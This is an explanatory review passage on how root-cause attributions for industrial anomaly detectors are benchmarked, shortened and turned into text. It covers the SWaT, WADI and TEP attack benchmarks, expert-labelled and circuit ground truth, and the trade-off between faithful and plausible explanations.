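### Scoring a ranking

Two measures are common in these tests. One is AvgRank, which comes from *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), a paper on industrial control systems (ICS).

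- top-k accuracy = faults with the true component in the first k places / all faults tested
- AvgRank = average over all faults of (place of the true component / number of components)

Lower AvgRank scores are better. A manipulated sensor ranked 7th of 51 scores 7/51 = 0.137. A random ranking of 51 components would average about 0.51, put the right component first 2% of the time and include it in the top ten 20% of the time. Dividing by the number of components allows comparisons between plants, since tenth place is a much better result among 500 sensors than among 12.

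Both measures are worth reporting. One method might always rank the true component 7th, while another ranks it 1st half the time and 13th the other half. Both have an AvgRank of 0.137, but an operator who has time to check only one component would much prefer the second method.

### The 2024 benchmark

Before 2024, the published figures for industrial plants were encouraging but came from very few attacks. According to Fung and colleagues, Kravchik and Shabtai correctly located eight of ten attacks in the SWaT water-treatment data by looking at the readings with the largest prediction errors. They left out the other 22 attacks in the data and accepted between one and four readings as the answer, depending on the attack. Another study used only two attacks.

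Fung and colleagues tested 156 manipulations from three datasets.

| Dataset | Origin | Manipulations | Size, in multiples of the usual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Real water-treatment testbed, 32 attacks | 43 | 0.06 to 36 |
| WADI | Real water-distribution testbed, 15 attacks | 24 | 0.5 to 91 |
| TEP | Simulated chemical process | 89 | 2 to 5 |

When an attack changed several components at once, Fung and colleagues scored each component separately. They ran five detectors. Two were statistical methods, AR and PASAD, which model each reading separately. The other three were small neural networks, one convolutional (CNN) and two recurrent (GRU and LSTM), that predict the next readings from the previous 50.

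The simplest explanation ranks components by prediction error at the moment of detection. The table shows how often this ranking found the manipulated component, counting only the manipulations that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
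| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

For the neural detectors, the manipulated component had the largest error in 24% to 39% of cases, which is far better than chance but well short of eight in ten. If undetected manipulations count as failures, the CNN's 39% falls to 26% (40 of 156). The statistical detectors detected more manipulations but explained them worse, probably because a detector that models each reading separately cannot account for one reading responding to another.

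Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods: counterfactual replacement, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, and four gradient-based methods. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a more flexible model to the variations of the flagged data. To choose the most promising methods, they first ran a test on normal data. They treated the network's prediction as the correct answer, which made the error exactly zero, and then shifted one input. On SWaT with the CNN, SHAP and the saliency map (the gradient multiplied by the input) ranked the shifted input 2.6th on average. LEMNA ranked it 3.8th, and ranking by prediction error placed it 16.4th.

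The order reversed on the actual manipulations, so a designer who had run only the clean test would have picked the wrong method. At the moment of detection, the prediction error had a lower AvgRank than all three of these methods for all three networks.

### Detection can come too early or too late

One reason for the reversal is timing. In one SWaT attack, the attackers falsified the reading of a chemical sensor called AIT504, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The prediction error for that sensor was too small to raise an alert. The GRU raised an alert more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and many readings looked abnormal.

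An early alert causes the opposite problem. The attribution methods examine the 50 readings before detection, so if the detector fires five seconds into an attack, 45 of those readings are still normal. Fung and colleagues compared early and late detections, then recomputed the attributions with a window that began exactly when the attack did. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN:

| Ranking method | Detected within 50 s | Detected at 50–99 s | Detected at 100 s or later | All, at detection | All, window starts with the attack |
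|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.095 | 0.187 | 0.164 |
| Saliency map | 0.304 | 0.145 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.164 |
| SHAP | 0.279 | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.167 |
| LEMNA | 0.388 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0.112 |
| Manipulations | 52 | 10 | 41 | 103 | 103 |

With the better window, LEMNA's AvgRank fell from 0.246 to 0.112. In a plant with 51 components, this means the real cause moved from about 13th place to 6th in LEMNA's ranking. LEMNA was then the best method for all three networks.

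Fung and colleagues emphasise the harm from both early and late detection, but in these figures the earliest alerts had the worst explanations. LEMNA's score of 0.388 for the earliest alerts is not far from random, while its score for the latest alerts was its best. Late detection mainly hurt the saliency map and SHAP. The first three columns contain different attacks, so comparing them is only suggestive. Still, the weak results for early alerts matter because plant operators want alerts as early as possible.

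An operator can't choose the better window during an attack, because nobody in the control room knows when the attack began. Fung and colleagues took the start times from the records of the experiments. They suggest using attribution after an incident, when an engineer can try several start times on the plant's archived readings. This could help even if the detector missed the attack. With the better window, LEMNA's AvgRank on attacks that the CNN had missed was 0.106, about the same as on detected ones, while the ranking by prediction error worsened to 0.334.

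### Valves that are either open or closed

The type of component also matters. Some actuators, such as pumps that run at any speed, take continuous values, while many valves are simply on or off. With the CNN and the better window, the AvgRanks were:

| Ranking method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
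| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Fung and colleagues think the attribution methods do badly with on/off actuators because they treat the two states as ordinary numbers. A gradient, for instance, measures the effect of opening a valve very slightly, but this valve can only be open or closed. Another likely reason is that a wrongly closed valve still gives a normal reading, since valves close every day. Here the closure is abnormal only because the tank behind the valve is full, and the unusual numbers appear in the levels and flows around it.

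Part of the difference may have other causes. All the attacks on several components at once come from SWaT and WADI, where on/off valves are common. LEMNA's AvgRank with the CNN was 0.252 for attacks on several components and 0.070 for attacks on a single component. Data from real plants are also noisier than simulated data. The benchmark cannot fully separate these effects.

Every method had more difficulty attributing small manipulations than large ones. This limits the practical value of the good results, because an operator could often spot a very large deviation on an ordinary trend chart.

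### Combining several methods

Because prediction error worked better for sensors and the attribution methods worked better for continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. After scaling the three sets of numbers to make them comparable, they computed:

- score for a sensor = prediction error + saliency map + LEMNA
- score for an actuator = prediction error + β × (saliency map + LEMNA)

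A β of 2.5 and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after the alert gave the best practical results. On average, this ensemble outperformed each of its parts, whether the window started with the attack or followed the alert.

The wait helps after an early alert because the window has time to fill with abnormal readings. It doesn't require knowing the start time, but it doesn't help when an alert is already late, and it could use up 50 seconds of the two minutes an operator has. Fung and colleagues also chose β on the same attacks they used to evaluate it. This is probably a minor problem, since any value between about 1.5 and 3.25 was close to the best in their tests.

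Averaging methods protects against choosing the worst one but can do worse than the best one. In a sample run published with the code, on a single SWaT attack, the manipulated component's average rank after detection was 14.0 by prediction error, 2.8 by the ensemble and 1.3 by the saliency map alone, though nobody could have known beforehand that the saliency map would do best.

### Newer results on the water-treatment data

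The benchmark is more than two years old, and newer methods try to account for the dependence between sensors directly. Mishra and colleagues (2026) replace each sensor's readings with readings from similar normal periods. They tested this method on SWaT and measured recall, which is the share of an attack's manipulated components that appear in the top k places, averaged over attacks. The first row below shows the recall expected from a random ordering of 51 components.

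| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| Conditional replacement, UMAP version | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| Conditional replacement, neural-network version | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |

ShaTS is a form of Shapley values designed for time series. UMAP is a standard technique for compressing data while keeping similar items close together. Both versions of the conditional method were clearly better than ShaTS at ranking a cause in the top three, and Kernel SHAP did no better than chance. For the attack on the sensor AIT504, the neural-network version assigned 93% of the total attribution to that sensor.

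Results differed sharply between attacks, which the average does not show. In the detailed results, the neural-network version ranked none of the manipulated components in the top three for 14 of the 36 attacks. The UMAP version also failed on 14, including ten of the same attacks. For at least five attacks, the neural-network version ranked no manipulated component in the top ten. An operator would see the same kind of display for these failures as for the attacks the method explained almost perfectly.

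A ranking can also be right overall but wrong for most of an attack. Mishra and colleagues define a temporal score that combines how early a true cause enters the top three with how much of the attack it stays there. On the first attack, the neural-network version ranked the manipulated valve in the top three overall, but its temporal score was only 0.104. By that definition, the valve was in the top three for at most about a tenth of the attack, so someone watching the live display would mostly have seen other names.

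Window length mattered here too, with the neural-network version's top-three recall falling from 0.592 to 0.287 as the window grew from 5 to 200 readings. This fits the finding that attributions get worse as more of the plant reacts, although a long window can also contain more normal data from before the attack.

It's hard to say how much progress these results represent, because Mishra and colleagues compared their method with six others but not with a ranking by prediction or reconstruction error, which had been hard to beat in the 2024 benchmark. There, the error ranking placed 57% of the manipulated components in the top five when used with the CNN. This figure can't be compared directly with the conditional method's 0.601, because the two come from different detectors, attacks and ways of counting. Testing both methods on the same alerts would take little effort and would settle the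 question.

The second dataset in the paper, from a distributed computing system, has only ten metrics, so every method's top-ten recall is 1.000. Kernel SHAP's top-three recall is 0.311, barely above the 0.300 that a random order would get.

### When an expert marks the fault

In many settings nobody can manipulate the machine, so an expert has to supply the answers. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, did this for an industrial wood planer. A microphone had recorded the planer in ten-second clips, some of which captured boards that broke, got stuck or were unevenly thick. For 46 of the abnormal clips, the researchers marked the seconds in which an expert could clearly hear the problem.

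They compared two detectors. One was an ordinary autoencoder, and the other was a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in parts of the recording that the training program has hidden. For each, they checked whether the peaks of six kinds of explanation fell within the marked seconds, using the F-score:

- F-score = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false peaks + missed seconds)

The best explanation scored 0.63 for the masked autoencoder and 0.55 for the ordinary one. An explanation would score 0.63 if, for example, it highlighted 63% of the marked seconds and 63% of the seconds it highlighted were marked. The masked autoencoder was slightly worse at detection, but the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs. If the difference is real, a factory might have to choose between somewhat better alerts and somewhat better explanations.

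Elrashid and colleagues also measured fidelity, by replacing the highlighted sounds with the network's reconstruction of them and checking how far the error fell. The methods ranked differently on the two measures. For the masked autoencoder, the saliency map had the best F-score, but the map of reconstruction errors was the most faithful. Integrated gradients were more faithful than the saliency map but less accurate about when the problem occurred. However, the fidelity test favours the error map almost by design, because that map highlights the sounds with the largest errors, and replacing those sounds is an obvious way to reduce the error.

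The F-score may be lower than 0.63 on other recordings, because Elrashid and colleagues left out clips in which the fault was unclear and reported the best result from a range of cut-offs for what counts as a peak. The 46 clips included only two broken boards. The marks show when the planer sounded wrong, which helps a technician find the right moment in a recording but not identify what made the board stick.

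The German research centre DFKI points out that marks like these usually test plausibility rather than fidelity. If a detector picked up a faint vibration that the expert could not hear, a correct explanation would lose points for highlighting it.

An explanation can also miss the real cause because the detector relied on the wrong evidence. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) compared explanations of an image detector with the marked defects and found images that the detector had flagged for the wrong reasons. An explanation that points away from the defect in such an image may be faithful to the detector. It would fail the root-cause test but give developers a good reason to repair the detector.

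### Exact answers from digital circuits

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel avoided relying on human judgement by using systems small enough to check completely. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (2024) uses four standard digital circuits, the smallest with five inputs, two outputs and six logic gates. The researchers created anomalies by modifying gates so that the circuit gave outputs its design does not allow.

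An explanation should name the influential inputs, using a definition adapted from game theory. An input is influential if flipping it, from 0 to 1 or the reverse, changes the output. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If its inputs are 1 and 0, flipping the second changes the output from 0 to 1, while flipping the first changes nothing, so only the second input is influential. The smallest circuit has 32 possible combinations of inputs and the largest, with 14 inputs, has 16,384, so a computer can check every one.

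The framework then compares these answers with the explanations from LIME and two versions of SHAP. It measures correctness, and it tests robustness by adding irrelevant inputs and checking whether the explanations start to include them.

The paper criticises Takeishi and Kawahara's test for disturbing one input at a time, which ignores the relationships between inputs. In a circuit with a modified gate, each input can be normal by itself, and the anomaly is that the output no longer follows from the inputs.

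This makes the circuits a better test of how explanations handle combinations, including combinations of on/off values. But the broken part is a gate, while the correct answer in this framework is a list of influential signals, so an explanation could get a perfect score without telling a technician which gate to replace. Circuits also lack the delays, noise and gradual wear that complicate the water-treatment data. A method that fails on them is therefore probably unsuitable for on/off systems, and one that passes still needs to be tested in a plant.

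### What injected faults leave out

The easiest way to get more labelled faults is to alter recorded data. Mishra and colleagues took data from a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and added spikes, constant shifts, noise, slow drifts, clipped values and complete dropouts to selected sensors. They report that their method consistently found the altered sensors, but they give no success rate for this test.

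An altered recording is an easy test for nearly any method, because the rest of the plant does not react. If a real temperature sensor fails, the control system may respond to the false reading and change the fuel, the gas flow and eventually every other temperature. In the altered recording, the other hundred sensors keep their original readings, so the changed one stands out. This especially helps the conditional method, which uses the other sensors to find comparable normal periods. Simulators and real testbeds avoid this problem because the process responds to the manipulation.

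The shape of the fault matters as well. Most attacks in public datasets set a reading to a constant, far from normal. Fung and colleagues also simulated manipulations that reach the same size gradually, or that add a constant to the real reading and so preserve its natural noise. For the five cases that all three networks detected in every form, the CNN gave these results:

| | Constant value | Added constant | Gradual increase |
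|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to detection | 200 s | 694 s | 1,232 s |
| AvgRank, prediction error | 0.075 | 0.140 | 0.147 |
| AvgRank, LEMNA | 0.117 | 0.423 | 0.551 |

LEMNA went from good to no better than random, while the plain error ranking got only moderately worse. Five cases are very few, but sensors often drift slowly as they age, so a test with only sudden faults could lead a plant to choose the wrong method.

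Tests can also leave out the most serious faults. Fung and colleagues attempted 100 manipulations of the simulated chemical process, but 11 shut it down and produced no usable data. Other faults, such as a leaking pipe, have no sensor that directly corresponds to them. An explanation that ranks sensors can at best name one near the leak, and testers have to decide in advance whether to count that as correct.

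The recorded data may have changed in ways unrelated to the labelled faults. Shi and colleagues found that most normal SWaT test data exceeded the thresholds of four detectors, and they saw a similar problem on WADI. For two detectors on WADI, a randomly chosen moment during an attack had only about a 45% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal moment. Updating the statistics that define normal residuals raised this to 77% and 79%. Before the update, much of what looked abnormal was unrelated to the attacks. A root-cause test on such data may penalise an explanation for correctly naming a sensor whose normal behaviour has changed.

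Finally, these tests include only real faults, while most of an operator's alerts are false. In the earlier example, about 8% of alerts were real. If the top-ranked component were the true cause in 39% of those, it would be the true cause in about 3% of all alerts. False alerts have no faulty component, but a method that always ranks the components will still put one first.

A plant can fill some of these gaps with its own maintenance records, which contain the faults that occur there in roughly their real proportions. Each case needs to include the component that was repaired and, if possible, when the trouble began. The plant should add a sample of false alarms, compare the method it wants to buy with a random ranking and an error ranking, and report results for slow faults and on/off valves separately. Even 30 such cases might reveal a weakness that a test with hundreds of injected spikes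 would miss.

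## Shortening an explanation and what is lost

A complete attribution has a line for every sensor, which is more than an operator can read in two minutes. Designers can shorten it to the top few lines. This makes it easier to read, but it then describes less of what the detector computed and can omit something the operator needs to decide.

### Three lines or eleven

Suppose a detector adds up contributions from 34 sensors and raises an alert. Three sensors contribute 30%, 18% and 12% of the score. The other 31 share the remaining 40% equally, at about 1.3% each. The alert threshold is 70% of the score.

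| Lines shown | Share of the score covered | Enough to raise the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | No |
| 3 | 60% | No |
| 10 | 69.0% | No |
| 11 | 70.3% | Yes |
| 34 | 100% | Yes |

A three-line explanation, with one sensor per line, covers 60% of the score. If the other sensors had contributed nothing, the score would have stayed below the threshold and triggered no alert. Each line is therefore correct, but the three together don't account for the alert. The shortest explanation that does has eleven lines, eight of them about sensors that contribute little individually.

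How much this matters depends on the reader. Without the top three sensors the score would fall to 40%, so seeing those three is probably enough for an operator who wants to know what to inspect. An engineer deciding whether the threshold is too low needs to see more, because this alert depended on small deviations across the plant that the display hides.

The display would show the same three lines if four more sensors contributed 10% each and the remaining 27 contributed nothing. That pattern might come from a fault spreading through one machine, while an even spread might come from a start-up or a change in the weather. An operator trying to dismiss a false alarm would want to know which it was. Rescaling the three lines to add up to 100% would make matters worse, because 30%, 18% and 12% would become 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first sensor would seem to account for half the alert.

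### What seven practitioners preferred

Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how long such a list should be. They showed each person sample output for an attack on the SWaT water-treatment plant, with the components ranked by attribution. They varied the number of components shown and the stated chance that the list would miss the manipulated one. The respondents rated each combination from 1, "not at all useful", to 5, "extremely useful". These are the average ratings, with the chance of a miss in brackets:

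| Components shown | Low chance of a miss | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.86 (20%) | 2.00 (40%) | 1.29 (70%) |
| 5 | 4.14 (10%) | 2.57 (30%) | 1.57 (50%) |
| 10 | 4.29 (5%) | 2.86 (20%) | 1.57 (40%) |
| 20 | 4.43 (5%) | 3.14 (10%) | 2.14 (30%) |
| All 34 | 2.43 (0%) | | |

The respondents rated the complete list, which never misses the cause, well below a five-component list with a 10% chance of missing it. They seem to have been willing to accept some risk of error in exchange for a shorter list. They were much less willing when the chance of a miss was 50%, and rated the five-component list only 1.57.

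Ratings from seven people can't establish much more than that. If one person changes a rating by one point, the average moves by 0.14. The average ratings of 4.14, 4.29 and 4.43 correspond to totals of 29, 30 and 31 points, so in that column twenty components beat five by only two points. Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners prefer to see the top 10 to 20, but so small a difference is weak support for that conclusion. The evidence for an effect of accuracy is stronger. The total for five components fell from 29 points to 11 as the chance of a miss rose, and since nobody could lower a rating by more than four points, at least five of the seven must have lowered theirs.

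The longer lists also had lower miss rates in nearly every case, which may make them look better than they are. At a 10% chance of a miss, a list of five components scored 4.14 and a list of twenty scored 3.14. The shorter list also scored higher at 30% and 40%, the two tied at 20%, and the longer list scored slightly higher only at 5%. Respondents may have wanted longer lists only because those missed less, or they may have judged each miss rate against the others they saw for a list of the same length.

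They disagreed in their comments. Two generally wanted more information, while another wanted less because investigating false leads takes effort. A fourth suggested at most ten sensors with minimal error, depending on how much work each takes to test. Two others doubted that operators would trust a model with a high error rate.

The rating of 4.14 is also for a better method than the researchers had. The high and medium miss rates in the table roughly match those of the plain error ranking on SWaT and the ensemble, respectively. Most of the respondents worked in security or engineering, but only four reported using machine-learning detectors. No respondent had to use the lists to diagnose anything.

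### Revealing one input at a time

A designer doesn't have to fix the length in advance. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, propose showing the inputs one at a time, most important first, until the analyst can decide. They measure such an explanation by its minimum feature prefix:

- minimum feature prefix = smallest number of inputs, in the given order, from which the analyst recognises the anomaly

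A lower number means the analyst has less to read. The concern is that an analyst who faces dozens of readings may overlook the few that matter, causing the whole system to miss an anomaly the detector caught.

The method they recommend works for detectors that estimate how probable a set of readings is. It begins with the reading that is least probable by itself. At each later step, it adds the reading that makes the combination least probable:

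- next input = the one that minimises f(inputs chosen so far, this input)

Here f is the detector's probability density for those inputs alone. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried the reverse, which ranks inputs by how much more normal the data look without them. The two approaches resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. Starting with no inputs and adding them was never significantly worse than removing inputs, and it was significantly better on four of seven datasets. They suggest that removing a single input often changes the score too little to rank the inputs clearly, and the first few inputs matter most in a short explanation.

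Testing this with people on thousands of datasets would be impractical, so they simulated the analyst:

1. Take data in which the true anomalies are known.
2. Train a classifier for each combination of inputs, so that it can estimate the probability that a case is normal from those inputs alone.
3. Reveal the inputs in order until that probability drops to a set level.
4. Repeat with levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and average the three counts.

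They ran this on more than 10,000 test sets made from the seven datasets, which had 3 to 11 inputs each. Every method needed fewer inputs than a random order did. On a set of network intrusions from 1999 with 41 inputs, the recommended method needed about one input on average. So in principle an analyst could have recognised these attacks from one line instead of 41.

However, the simulated analyst had learned from labelled examples what the anomalies look like, whereas a control-room operator may never have seen the fault before. Most of these anomalies also seem easy to recognise, because an ideal explainer that could query the simulated analyst needed only about one input on most datasets.

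Anomalies in the relationship between readings are harder to reveal this way. When the two connected tanks read 2 and 0, the first line would be sensor 1's reading of 2. About one normal reading in twenty is at least that far from average, so an operator who stopped there might reasonably dismiss the alert. Sensor 2's reading of 0 is exactly average. The display should show both lines together because the problem is visible only when the operator compares them.

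The method also does little to help with false alarms. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help an analyst clear a normal case any faster, and their measure counts only real anomalies. In the earlier example, 92% of the alerts were false. Starting with the most suspicious reading might even slow the operator down, because the detector's inputs may not include the fact that would justify dismissing the alert, such as a scheduled start-up.

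### When people and detectors favour different evidence

A short explanation also has to make sense to its reader, and the evidence that makes sense to people often differs slightly from the evidence the model used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, measured this for language models that compare two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. The explanations were single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. For one claim about riots in Los Angeles, the important single words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", while a pair of phrases might link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

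To make the comparison fair, Sun kept the number of words equal across the three forms. In twelve comparisons, covering two models, two datasets and three attribution techniques, single words had the highest comprehensiveness seven times and word pairs five times. Phrases never ranked first, but they agreed better than single words with the evidence human annotators had marked. Single words often agreed with that evidence less than a random selection did.

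This is likely because phrases contain words such as "the most" and "in the", which a reader needs but the model hardly uses. When the length is fixed, these words leave less room for words that influence the prediction more.

However, phrases had the best sufficiency, one measure of fidelity, in seven of the twelve comparisons. This suggests that a readable excerpt can support the model's decision while leaving out much of what influenced it. The two models, BERT and BART, are old and small by current standards. The thesis notes that the algorithm that assembled the phrases may be partly responsible for their low comprehensiveness.

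Sun found a similar conflict in another experiment in the thesis, which compared two ways of generating written explanations from the extracted phrases. The version that stayed closer to the phrases was more faithful, but people rated the looser version as more helpful. Sun suggests that the phrases alone omitted context that readers considered important.

### Should an explanation aim to be convincing?

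Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that it would be wrong to respond to these preferences by simply optimising explanations for what people find convincing. People explain things for several reasons, including teaching, finding faults and persuading others. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right. A system designed to give plausible explanations therefore serves a goal that its user doesn't share. They liken such an explanation of a mistaken decision to a lie rather than an innocent mistake, and call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue".

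Jacovi and Goldberg show that a short explanation can mislead even if it meets a strict standard of fidelity. Some text classifiers select a few words and then predict from those words alone, which guarantees that the model used nothing else in the final step. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to predict the classifier's decision from the positions of the selected words, without access to the words themselves. For one such classifier of film reviews, the program was correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The selection step had apparently made part of the decision already. A reader who assumed that the model had weighed the highlighted words could therefore be wrong, though the experiment does not prove that the classifier used their positions.

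Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, are more concerned about faithful explanations that are useless to the people who receive them. They argue that fidelity to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of a decision. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews and used the answers to instruct ChatGPT. Then, for six reviews, 166 people compared ChatGPT's written explanations with highlighted words on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better).

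The participants preferred the text on all six qualities. The average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. Some complained that the highlights gave no reasons, and one asked for a short note beside them on why they were relevant. A ranked list of sensor codes probably has the same weakness.

The study is much weaker evidence that fidelity can be given up. Naveed and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so it is not surprising that people found the result persuasive. ChatGPT had classified every review in the test correctly, so nobody saw a convincing explanation of a wrong decision, the case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg most. Naveed and colleagues measured neither the fidelity of the explanations nor whether participants became better at spotting fakes. The highlights also came from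 a different classifier. Satisfaction and understandability ratings correlated at 0.99, so several of the ratings may reflect one general impression.

One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, then learned that this was not necessarily so. An explanation that appeals to such a belief will feel right even if the belief is false or the classifier did not use it.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Jacovi and Goldberg want users to understand the model's steps and then judge for themselves whether those steps are plausible, which requires a readable explanation. The remaining disagreement is over whether a designer may give up fidelity to gain readability. For alerts, this seems acceptable mainly when the explanation points the operator to something they can check quickly, such as a similar past fault, and the display labels it as a pointer. It is much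 riskier when the explanation is the main evidence for escalating. If 92 of every 100 alerts are false, text that makes each alert sound convincing pushes the operator toward escalating 92 false alerts.

### Would a simpler detector help?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes avoiding the conflict by using a model that doesn't need explaining. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that an explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need both. She also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities.

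The argument is relevant to many alerts because sensor readings are meaningful quantities. It is most persuasive for faults that a few rules or physical equations can detect. A designer should probably try those rules or equations before building an elaborate explanation for a neural network.

A transparent detector can still need an explanation that is too long to read. In the 34-sensor example, the score is a plain sum, but a complete explanation has 34 lines. For a complete explanation to fit in three lines, the detector would have to use only a few sensors, and it could then miss faults that appear only in the others.

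Text classifiers that predict from a few selected words give a rough idea of this loss of accuracy. In results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, three such systems made 13% to 22% more errors on film reviews than similar models that read the whole text. Two other comparisons showed no increase, and some showed a far larger one. These classifiers are still neural networks and are not interpretable in Rudin's sense, so they show only what restricting the input can do.

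A simple detector also doesn't necessarily model the plant more accurately. In the benchmark by Fung and colleagues, a linear detector that modelled each reading separately ranked the manipulated component first far less often than the neural networks did. An operator could have understood exactly why the linear detector fired and still inspected the wrong component.

### Shortening with less loss

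Jacovi and Goldberg propose a check, called predict-select-verify, that designers could apply to any short explanation. The model makes its decision from all the data. A program then selects a short piece of evidence and runs the model on that evidence alone to confirm that the decision stays the same. In the 34-sensor example, the three-line explanation fails the check and the eleven-line one passes. Passing shows that the evidence supports the decision, although other evidence may have mattered too. If eleven lines are too many, the display can keep three and state that those three would not have raised the alert by themselves. As with other removal tests, the result depends on the values that replace the readings hidden from the model.

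Comparing the alert with one alternative can shorten an explanation further. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research showing that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose a coal mill's motor current, temperature and vibration are all high, and the operator suspects a normal start-up. If current and temperature also rise during a start-up but vibration does not, the explanation needs to mention only the vibration. This works if the designer has guessed the right alternative, but an operator who suspected a broken vibration sensor would learn nothing from the explanation.

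The simplest remedy is to state what the list leaves out, as in "These three sensors account for 60% of the score; 31 others share the rest." This takes one line and would distinguish the alert whose score is spread evenly from the one with four more large contributors. It makes sense only for methods in which the sensors' contributions add up to the score, and a hurried operator might misread 60% as the probability of a fault.

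The share left out can also sound more alarming than it is. Suppose the score is 100 and each sensor's contribution is its deviation divided by its usual spread, then squared. A sensor working normally contributes 1 on average. The 31 minor sensors contribute about 1.3 each, so most of the missing 40% is noise that would be there on an ordinary day. After subtracting the usual contribution of 1 from every sensor, the top three account for 57 of the remaining 66 points, or 86%. The top three would also have raised the alert if the other sensors had contributed their usual 31 points, since 60 + 31 = 91. For this kind of score, it is probably better to show how far each contribution exceeds its usual level, as long as the data used to set that level are up to date.

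Another option is to show three lines and let the operator open the rest. People do look at details when they are easy to open. Sun reports a fact-checking study, led by Greta Warren, in which participants saw an AI system's verdict on a claim and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants' comments suggest they often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

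Operators may click less than the participants in that study, who had come to judge claims and had only two passages to read. An operator who spent an extra 30 seconds on each of 109 daily alerts would need another 55 minutes. Anything that could reverse the decision therefore has to be in the lines everyone sees, and the hidden part is better suited to checking and later investigation.

Grouping sensors into components can shorten the list without dropping any of the score. Suppose a pump has the first and third of the top sensors and ten of the minor ones, and a tank has the second and six of the minor ones. The pump's contributions add up to 55% and the tank's to 26%. Two lines now cover 81% of the score, more than eleven lines did before, and a field operator can go and look at both components.

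Grouping also removes some disagreements between attribution methods. For the two connected tanks, one way of calculating Shapley values assigned the whole score to sensor 1, while another divided it between both sensors. A single line for "tank level sensors" would show the same total either way. The operator would have to check both sensors, but the data don't justify singling one out.

The shorter explanation loses detail because the pump's line no longer shows which of its twelve sensors is abnormal, and contributions of +20 and −15 on one machine would add up to a harmless-looking 5. Like the phrases in Sun's experiments, a group includes members that hardly affected the result. Large groups can also appear responsible merely because of their size. If the other 15 minor sensors were all on one boiler, the boiler would get 19% of the score, slightly more than the 18% from the tank's badly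 deviating sensor. Subtracting each group's usual contribution would correct most of this. It would not help with a fault between groups, such as a leak in the pipe from the pump to the tank, because the effects would still be divided between two lines and neither would mention the pipe.

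## Having a language model write the explanation

A list of two machines with percentages is short enough to read, but the operator still has to work out what "Pump: 55%" means and what to check. A large language model, a program trained to generate text, can put the numbers into sentences and add facts from logs and manuals. Readers may well like the result, as participants in the fake-review study did.

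A separate detector computes the anomaly score, and the language model receives only a record of that computation. One advantage over asking a model to explain its own verdict is that anyone can compare the explanation with the record.

### From attribution to text

Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, describes a typical design for a water-treatment plant. A separate detector supplies the sensor attributions. The system then searches plant documents and MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against industrial control systems, and a language model combines the results into an explanation. Systems of this kind can work in five steps:

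1. An attribution method divides the anomaly score among the sensors.
2. A search program retrieves passages about those sensors from manuals, diagrams and logs.
3. The language model drafts a text from the attributions and the passages.
4. A checker compares the draft with both and returns or blocks it if it contains errors.
5. The display shows the text, ideally next to the readings it describes.

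Each step can add an error. Suppose a water tank leaks, and its level is 1.2 metres when the detector expects 2.0. The controller runs pump 2 harder to refill the tank, which raises the inflow and the pump's motor current. The level accounts for 55% of the anomaly score, the inflow for 20%, the motor current for 10% and other sensors for 15%.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Most of the score goes to the inflow, so every later step starts from the wrong sensor |
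| Retrieval | The search returns the troubleshooting page for pump 2 and nothing about the tank |
| Drafting | The text describes the level as too high, or blames a valve that is not in the attribution |
| Checking | The checker misreads a vague sentence and lets an error through |
| Display | The screen omits a warning that two attribution methods disagreed |

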